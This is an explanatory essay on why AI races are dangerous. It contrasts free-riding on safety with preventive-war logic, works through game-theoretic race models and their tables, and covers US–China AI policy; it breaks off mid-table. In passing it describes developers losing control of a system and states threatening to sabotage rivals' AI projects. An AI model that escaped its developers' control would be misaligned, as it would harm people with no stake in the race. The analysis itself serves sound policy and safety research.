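# Free-riding on safety and preventive war as explanations of AI race danger

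## Two accounts of why an AI race is dangerous

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Many researchers think racing toward either is dangerous, and they have borrowed two older theories to explain why. One, mostly from economics, is about why people spend too little on things that benefit everybody. The other, from the study of war, is about what a country does when it sees a rival about to become much stronger.

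A hypothetical race can illustrate both accounts. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each trying to build superintelligence, and Alder is about three months ahead. Each would like to run four months of safety tests before switching on its next system. Alder's managers know that if they run all the tests, Birch may pass them. Birch's managers know that their best hope of catching up is to run fewer tests than Alder does. Both skip some tests, and one of the systems has a fault that the skipped tests would have caught. Its developer loses control of it, and the damage reaches customers, neighbors and foreigners, most of whom had no stake in the race.

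In another version of the story, Alder and Birch test their systems as carefully as anyone could ask, and both systems work as intended. But Alder's lead keeps growing, and Birch's government expects that Alder's government will be able to dictate terms to it within a year. Alder's government promises not to, and may mean it, but Birch's government would have no way to enforce that promise later. So it sabotages or bombs Alder's data centers while it still can.

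The two theories here explain only how competition itself can produce an accident or an attack that none of the competitors wanted. People have other worries about racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn not only of war and the loss of human control but also that the country that starts the race may lose it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that whoever controlled the winning system could overwhelm the winning state's own democracy.

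### Spending too little on safety

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Street lighting is one example, and a lower chance of an AI catastrophe is another. When Alder runs an extra month of tests, it spends money and loses time, while Birch and people on other continents become a little safer for free. Free-riding means benefiting from others' spending on a public good while spending too little oneself, and it requires no malice. Suppose the extra month would cost Alder $1 billion and spare the world $10 billion in expected losses (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability), of which only $200 million would have fallen on Alder. The tests are well worth the cost for the world as a whole, but Alder would spend $800 million more than it would save. Birch's managers make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion.

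An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. The hazard externality is the part of the risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others, in this example $9.8 billion of the $10 billion. Alder also hurried because it wanted to arrive before Birch. That private gain from being first, the contest for the prize, would tempt Alder to rush even if it had to pay for all the damage itself. The two motives are easy to confuse, and researchers now try to separate them in formal models of AI races. Gan (2026), for instance, calculates the contest and the externality separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

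The free-riding account draws on theory from the 1960s. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each of them enjoys the result whether or not he contributes, and because each one's share of the result shrinks as the group grows. He allowed an exception when one member's share is so large that he gains by providing the good alone, in which case the smaller members free-ride on him. The ecologist Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) describes herdsmen on a shared pasture. Each keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented fisheries, forests and irrigation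 systems whose users had set and enforced limits without a government, so the tragedy is a tendency that people sometimes overcome.

The AI version of the argument has wide support, usually with qualifications. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which more than 100 experts worked, concludes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that racing may go against the shared interests of people, businesses and countries if it involves cutting corners. It also cites business polling in which safety and risk are a leading obstacle to adopting AI, which gives companies some selfish reason to spend on safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that competition can become a collective-action problem under some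 conditions but does not always make AI less safe.

### Fearing what a rival will become

In the second account, the danger comes from a commitment problem, in which a deal suits both sides now but one side will have reason to break it later. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner if the prisoner will promise not to identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise, but both men know that once free he will have every reason to go to the police.

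Between states, such a problem usually comes from shifting power, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. A rising state can offer its neighbor generous terms today, but in ten years it will be strong enough to break them. The neighbor may therefore prefer a war now, while its odds are tolerable, to a peace whose terms the other side can later rewrite.

Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that major wars tend to be started by strong states that expect to decline, and counted Germany's fear of a growing Russia before 1914 among his cases. These accounts leave open why the two sides do not strike a bargain. James Fearon addressed that question in "Rationalist Explanations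 for War" (1995), the best-known statement of the bargaining model of war. War destroys lives and resources, so some deal without fighting should leave both sides better off. Part of Fearon's answer was that shifting power can prevent such a deal. Even a perfectly informed and rational Sparta could have chosen to fight, because Athens had no way to guarantee that it would keep to a deal once it grew stronger.

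Ordinary shifts in power take decades, which gives everyone time to adjust. Those who apply the theory to AI have in mind a faster shift, in which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the phrase caught on in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the ideas that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing the race would be much less frightening without such an advantage. The advantage is also a big assumption. According to Katzke and Futerman, who speak of a "decisive military advantage", superintelligence would have to increase military capability very rapidly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to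 undermine the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

Fearon himself doubts that the nuclear condition would hold. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the research institute RAND, he argues that even a state with AGI could not count on destroying all of a well-prepared opponent's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons in one strike, because the operation would require thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Another contributor, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller, accepts that such a strike may be impossible but thinks the danger would remain, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a false belief that the rival is about to win could lead them to attack just as a true one could.

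### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the other side is about to strike. It attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and the rival may have no plan to strike. Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, is the standard example of preemption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive. The distinction matters in law and in argument. Nichols (2009), in *Striking First*, notes that governments have long accepted preemption as an answer to a clear threat but have traditionally regarded prevention as unwise and immoral. The American government called its 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, while many scholars called it preventive because no Iraqi attack was imminent.

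People who write about AI often use "preemption" for what scholars of international relations call prevention. Katzke and Futerman warn of a "preemptive attack" on American data centers and chip factories, by which they mean an attack made before superintelligence exists. In their scenario the United States is not about to attack anyone, so a political scientist would call the strike preventive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the word without any violence in mind, to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. It describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer hurries because it believes that its competitors are less careful and would do more harm by arriving first. This is the same kind of behavior as the race among Alder and Birch's managers, not preventive war.

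An AI race could lead to preemptive or preventive attacks. Rendall and colleagues expect faster, more automated weapons to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and think that even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make them quick to shoot. A state can reduce this danger of preemption by making its own forces hard to destroy, so that waiting carries little risk. The second theory is about prevention, where a state fears what a rival will be able to do some years from now. Reducing that fear requires either believable promises about how the rival will act then or a smaller shift in the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

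### Companies and states

Companies in one country compete under the same government. If Birch were an ordinary firm and its managers paid someone to burn down Alder's data center, the police would investigate and a court could send them to prison. Mueller mentions the possibility of AI companies attacking their commercial rivals only in a footnote. The government can also impose the same limit on every competitor at once, so that neither firm loses ground by testing properly. If the firms sign a contract, a judge can enforce it. These companies therefore mainly face the first problem, underspending on safety, and their government has the power to fix it.

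States exist in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that there is no world government above them. No police force protects a state that falls behind, and no court can make a stronger state keep a treaty. States can free-ride on each other's caution, as firms do, but they also have reason to fear each other's future power. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom on safety, but that this is much harder across national borders.

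In practice, the roles of companies and states overlap. Private companies do much of the most advanced work, and as the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in the RAND collection, their timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments. A foreign state that wanted to slow the United States down would have to attack the property of private firms. The overlap also makes domestic regulation a weaker remedy, because a government that sees its companies as competing in a national race may not want to slow them. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground as a reason against it.

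### The United States and China in late 2026

Most of this literature is about the United States and China. The United States has the larger AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China and accuses Chinese developers of copying American models by "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China denies the accusation. The article also lists how to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack as an open question, and both theories are relevant to this risk.

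Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and in September they agreed in Washington to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Analysts disagree about whether China is racing toward AGI at all. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of it in what Beijing says or does in public, and warn that American talk of a race could bring one about. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. It recommends a diplomatic channel with China, and also a scenario exercise to rehearse the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep Beijing from getting AGI.

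One question is how well each theory fits what companies and governments have done so far: whether developers have cut back on safety because a rival was close behind, and whether any state has treated another's AI program as something to stop by force. The theories also have different implications for policy. A law that made every developer run the full list of tests could have prevented the accident in the first version of the story, but it would not have reassured the government behind Birch, which feared Alder's system because the system worked.

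## Why competing developers provide too little safety

Suppose three developers are each deciding whether to spend $1 billion on safety. Each $1 billion that any of them spends lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough to save each of the three $400 million in expected losses. Together they save $1.2 billion, so the group gains $200 million overall, but the developer that spent the money is $600 million worse off.

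If each unit a developer spends on safety returns 0.4 to every developer, the one that spends it loses 0.6, whatever its rivals do. With three developers, if both rivals spend one unit, the third gets 0.8 if it spends nothing and a net 0.2 if it spends too. If neither rival spends, it gets nothing by holding back and loses 0.6 by spending. So nobody spends, and all three end up with nothing when each could have had 0.2. With five developers, each unit would return 2.0 to the group, but the developer that spent it would still lose 0.6.

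All three would sign a contract that made each of them pay, but it would reflect only their own interests. Suppose each unit spent on safety also saved the rest of the world 10 units, and the returns shrank as spending grew. The three would stop once another unit returned less than 1 unit to them combined, long before further spending stopped being worthwhile for everyone else.

### How much of the damage a developer bears

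A developer saves money by preventing harm only to the extent that others can make it pay for that harm. Companies in most industries spend on safety because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators issue fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures are weaker for AI companies. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developers may not know either. Many of the people harmed would not be the company's customers. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only a small part of the losses from the worst outcomes. A company worth $500 billion that caused $50 trillion of damage would lose at most 1 percent of that sum. Bengio and colleagues add that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for what an AI system does,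 which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one company's choices.

Competition weakens the incentive further, because companies that fear being overtaken cut back on testing, as Alder and Birch did. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until even the winner gains very little. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of a dangerous product. If so, AI companies might behave more like drug companies under similar rules.

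The argument depends on developers being rewarded for speed, and Askell and colleagues concede that the reward may be small. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of being early. Askell and colleagues also note that a company far ahead of its nearest competitor has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

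### How individual efforts combine

In the opening example everyone's spending adds up, but some kinds of safety work differently. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian builds on a distinction by Jack Hirshleifer and illustrates it with a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders (total effort) or on its lowest point (the weakest link). The city may also have several walls, of which only the highest matters (best effort).

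Small changes to the example cover the other two cases. For the weakest link, suppose that spending saves nothing until all three developers have paid, and then saves each of them 1.2. For best effort, suppose that one payment saves each developer 0.4 and further payments add nothing. The table shows what a developer gains or loses by paying its unit instead of keeping it.

| How efforts combine | If both rivals pay | If neither rival pays |
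|---|---|---|
| Total effort | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Weakest link | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Best effort | −1.0 | −0.6 |

In the weakest-link case, protection is only as strong as the smallest contribution. Developers then have no temptation to free-ride, because one that holds back while the others contribute ruins the protection for itself as well. But a developer that contributes alone wastes its whole contribution, so each will contribute only if it is confident that the others will. This is an assurance problem with two stable outcomes, in which either every developer contributes or none does.

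Varian shows the same thing when people can choose any amount of effort. Each person matches the other's effort up to their own preferred level, so they can settle anywhere from zero to the level preferred by whoever has the least to gain relative to the cost. If they all have the same costs and benefits, the highest of these levels is also the best one for the group, however many of them there are. In Varian's model, they settle on the highest level if they act in turn, because whoever moves first, in full view, can count on being matched.

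Experiments support the distinction. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute under each rule. As the theory predicts, free-riding was least common with a weakest link and most common with best effort. Assurance is still hard to achieve, though. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when people do not know each other's costs, a weakest-link problem has several stable outcomes, and even the best is inefficient.

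AI safety has elements of weakest-link, best-effort and total-effort problems. Security is a weakest link, because a thief who wants the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system) will go to the least guarded of several labs with equally good ones. Research on keeping AI under control is closer to best effort, because once one lab publishes a better method, everyone can use it. Accidents are a total-effort problem when each developer's risk is small, with the usual temptation to free-ride, even though one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. If each of three developers has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the combined chance is just under 3 percent, and a developer that eliminates its own risk reduces it to just under 2 percent. Its precautions help about as much whether or not the others are careful.

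Precautions reduce the combined risk by less when rivals are very dangerous. If each of the other two has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same precautions lower the combined risk only from 75.25 percent to 75 percent. A developer that believes its rivals are this dangerous has little reason to be careful unless it can be sure that they will be careful too.

### Racing to the Precipice

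*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that much later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works and a 30 percent chance of a disaster.

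Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level, *s*, times the enmity, *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety. Safety therefore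 falls as enmity rises and as more teams join.

The table uses their formulas for the chance of disaster, with μ set to 2. At that value, one team's capability can exceed another's by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
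| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the leader cuts safety just enough to keep the second-place team from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 picks a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70 percent chance of disaster, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own capability, strong ones can be careful because they are fairly confident of winning.

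Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. If μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both numbers at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and is private. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

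The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that safety only slows a team down. When the teams know either everything or nothing about capabilities, the danger disappears as enmity falls to zero, so the model mostly describes danger that comes from wanting to win. It leaves out developers that save money on testing without any wish to win, like the ones in the opening example.

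The other assumption is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, so that a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. Rivals that know each other's capabilities then compete less if they are far apart and cut more corners if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are nearly decisive, so in most races openness about capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own. Ignorance of a rival's capabilities can drive people to race. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

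Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions, as well as the winner's, affect the chance of disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side can leave some of the safety work to the other. This is free-riding in the strict sense, and it adds to the danger from rushing to win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of races between states, predicts that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

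*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made volunteers in a laboratory race more likely to choose unsafe options. This finding came from exploratory analysis. The experiment also could not show whether players would free-ride on each other's caution, because they risked only their own winnings.

### A game between two countries

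*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the danger of losing control of the system, of misuse and of conflict.

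Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one in four. The table shows a country's expected payoff when *c* is 1 and when *c* is 3.

| Shared cost | The country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although both would get 6 if they kept to the baseline. When the cost is 3, it is a coordination game. Each country does better by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. If its rival is accelerating, a country gets 3 by joining in and only 1 by holding back.

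The switch comes when *c* exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in the example. A country with a strong interest in being first can therefore still prefer restraint if accelerating does not improve its chances by much. Abraham and colleagues stress that perceptions matter. If both governments believe the cost is high, they have reason to cooperate, but each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

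The coordination game is a weakest-link problem, because one country accelerating is enough to cause the full cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If each country that accelerated added its own cost of 3, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither government would need assurance from the other. The case for verification in this model therefore depends partly on whether a second accelerating country adds to the danger.

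They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the cost is 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn at least 1 more per round. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI seems far off. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but that works only if they can detect cheating. The calculation assumes that the chance of AGI stays the same in every round, but in practice it would probably rise as research advanced. Newer models let developers change pace continuously, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026)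 two profit-seeking firms can sometimes slow down together without a government forcing them to.

### When rivalry makes products safer

Competition usually gives companies a reason to improve their products, and safety is one of the things customers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this in a market where one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has fewer costly accidents, so it can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

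The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety work helps every agency at once, but it negotiates its fee with each agency separately and collects only part of what the work is worth to them. Suppose that extra safety training would cost the provider $10 million and save ten agencies $2 million each. If the provider can claim 40 percent of the savings, it gets $8 million and does not do the training, even though the agencies would save $20 million in total. More competition does not always help, because it also cuts the agencies' profits, and Tsoy finds that this can reduce total spending on safety.

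These results fit the free-riding account better than they may seem to. Tsoy studies smaller errors that become rarer with more safety training, and leaves out catastrophic risks. His main model also has only one provider, so it cannot show what happens when several race each other. The agencies spend on safety because they lose money themselves when their chatbots misbehave. Travelers can avoid a bad chatbot by booking elsewhere, but customers have much less reason to pay extra for safety against catastrophes, because buying from the most careful developer doesn't protect them from a catastrophe that another developer causes.

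## How much of the danger is free-riding and how much is the contest to be first

Free-riding and the contest for the prize both lead companies to skip safety tests, so a company's behavior alone rarely shows how much each motive contributes. Armstrong and colleagues mostly modeled the wish to win, while Abraham and colleagues combined the prize and the shared cost in a single set of payoffs. Several papers from 2026 separate the two motives or work out how they interact.

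### Separating the two forces

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, is the most explicit attempt to separate free-riding from the contest to be first. In its model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, with safety fixed at 5 percent. When they race, each spends 50 percent on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the takeoff's length and risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

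In this model, using powerful systems adds danger every month, and training stronger ones adds danger with each advance. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and what researchers learn also makes later systems safer. A year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so slowing down gives researchers time to learn before the most dangerous period.

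If all three companies took one more month, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25 percent to about 27 percent. Because a catastrophe would wipe out everything the companies own, their stakes would then be worth more. Gan calls this gain the value of a month and puts it at 8.3 percent at racing speed. It shrinks as the companies slow down, because there is less danger left to remove.

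When a company decides alone, a month's delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Its own system accounts for a third of the danger, so its delay brings only a third of the 8.3 percent gain, or about 2.75 percent. The loss and the gain are equal, so the company has no reason to slow down. Its delay would help each rival just as much, but the company does not count this benefit to others, which is the hazard externality.

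A common rule would slow all three companies at once, so nobody's odds of winning would change. Each company would lose only 0.25 percent for each month of delay and would get the month's full value. The best rule for the three together would slow them until another month was worth only 0.25 percent. The takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the externality or both.

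| Does speed help win the prize? | Whose losses does a company count? | Companies slow until a month is worth | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Its own | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| No | Its own | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Yes | All three companies' | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | All three companies' | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The tiny research shares in the lower rows are enough to finish the takeoff only because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold.

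Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes free-riding first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the benefit of delay needs three times as much reason to slow down, which triples the effect of the contest along with everything else. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. Free-riding alone would raise the chance from 6 to 12 percent and the contest alone would raise it to 33 percent, so more than half of the gap exists only because the two occur together.

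The split between free-riding and the contest to be first changes if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and free-riding explains the larger part.

Gan infers how much a head start helps a company win rather than observing it. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, calculates that impatience and free-riding are not enough to explain that much spending, and makes the contest strong enough to explain the rest. The estimated strength of the contest is therefore partly a residual, and it would include any other reason for hurrying, such as pressure from investors or distrust of a rival's safety standards. In the main scenario, the fitted model implies that a one-year lead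 multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. In the 25 percent scenario, the same lead multiplies them by only about 1.1, although nothing about the market has changed.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest to be first. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates cover every way the future might go, though, so the chance during an all-out race should be higher.

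Gan also leaves out most of the people at risk, because the only losses a company ignores in this model are the other two companies'. Suppose the public stood to lose ten times what the three companies are worth together, and each company had to count that loss as well. By Gan's arithmetic, and leaving aside what the public gains from faster progress, each company would then slow down until a month was worth 0.25 percent. The chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent with the contest at full strength. If we count the harm to everyone, free-riding explains far more of the danger than the 35 percent implied by Gan's average.

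### When companies can watch each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that watch each other and can switch at any moment to any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The capability frontier is the more advanced company's level of capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Pacing means holding back development so that safety work can keep up, which in this model means advancing at exactly *g*.

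A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger with an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9.

When two companies both race, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, or 0.5, than when both pace. Each company's profits rise with its own progress (α = 2) and fall with its rival's (β = 1), so profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 when both race. The disaster rate of 0.9 outweighs that gain, so both companies do better if both pace. Pacing can be stable whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

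Racing is also stable in this example. Suppose a company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so by slowing to the threshold it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth and avoids a hazard of only 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until its rival caught up and 0.3448 by racing on, a difference of less than 2 percent but enough to keep the race going.

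With these profit rates, only racing is stable if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and only pacing is stable if it is above 1. Between those values, the companies could settle into either. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, to 0.2 and 0.4 if *g* is 0.8. The width of the middle range is (1 − *g*)β, so it depends on how much one company's progress hurts the other, which is the effect of the contest. If neither company lost anything from its rival's success, there would be no range in which both race although both would rather pace.

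A hazard below the lower boundary is low only relative to the profits from racing. Companies that race forever remain exposed to it, so a disaster is almost certain to happen eventually. They accept this partly because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

### Hidden capabilities

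AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies this with a version of its model in which a company sees a rival's new capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. A company that promises to pace can then race in secret. By the time the other company notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lasting lead.

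The temptation to race in secret grows with the lag before a rival notices. With the same profit rates, a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit. Racing against a rival that notices at once is worth 0.345, so nobody cheats. Racing in secret becomes worth more than pacing when the lag reaches about 0.6 of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, companies will not pace even with a very short lag, and if it is at or above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag.

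Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had already studied the speed of detection in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model where a company that stops cannot start again. Once both companies have stopped, there is no further danger, and they keep earning from what they have built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival stood still. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain.

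Quicker detection brings back a kind of free-riding, because each company would like to let the other stop first and follow only once it is sure the other has stopped. If the companies think it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is stable again.

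### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

The finance scholar David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026). In his model, two rivals, either companies or states, are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not. Tan asks when a rival would rather deploy first than let the other do so.

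Suppose the prize is worth 8, deployment costs 1 and the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The loser of the race gets none of the prize. The table shows one rival's expected payoff if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10 for each rival, and if it would mean a loss of 100. Tan's comparison covers the first two outcomes, and the last column adds the payoff if nobody deployed.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each | Deploy first | Let the other deploy | Nobody deploys |
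|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
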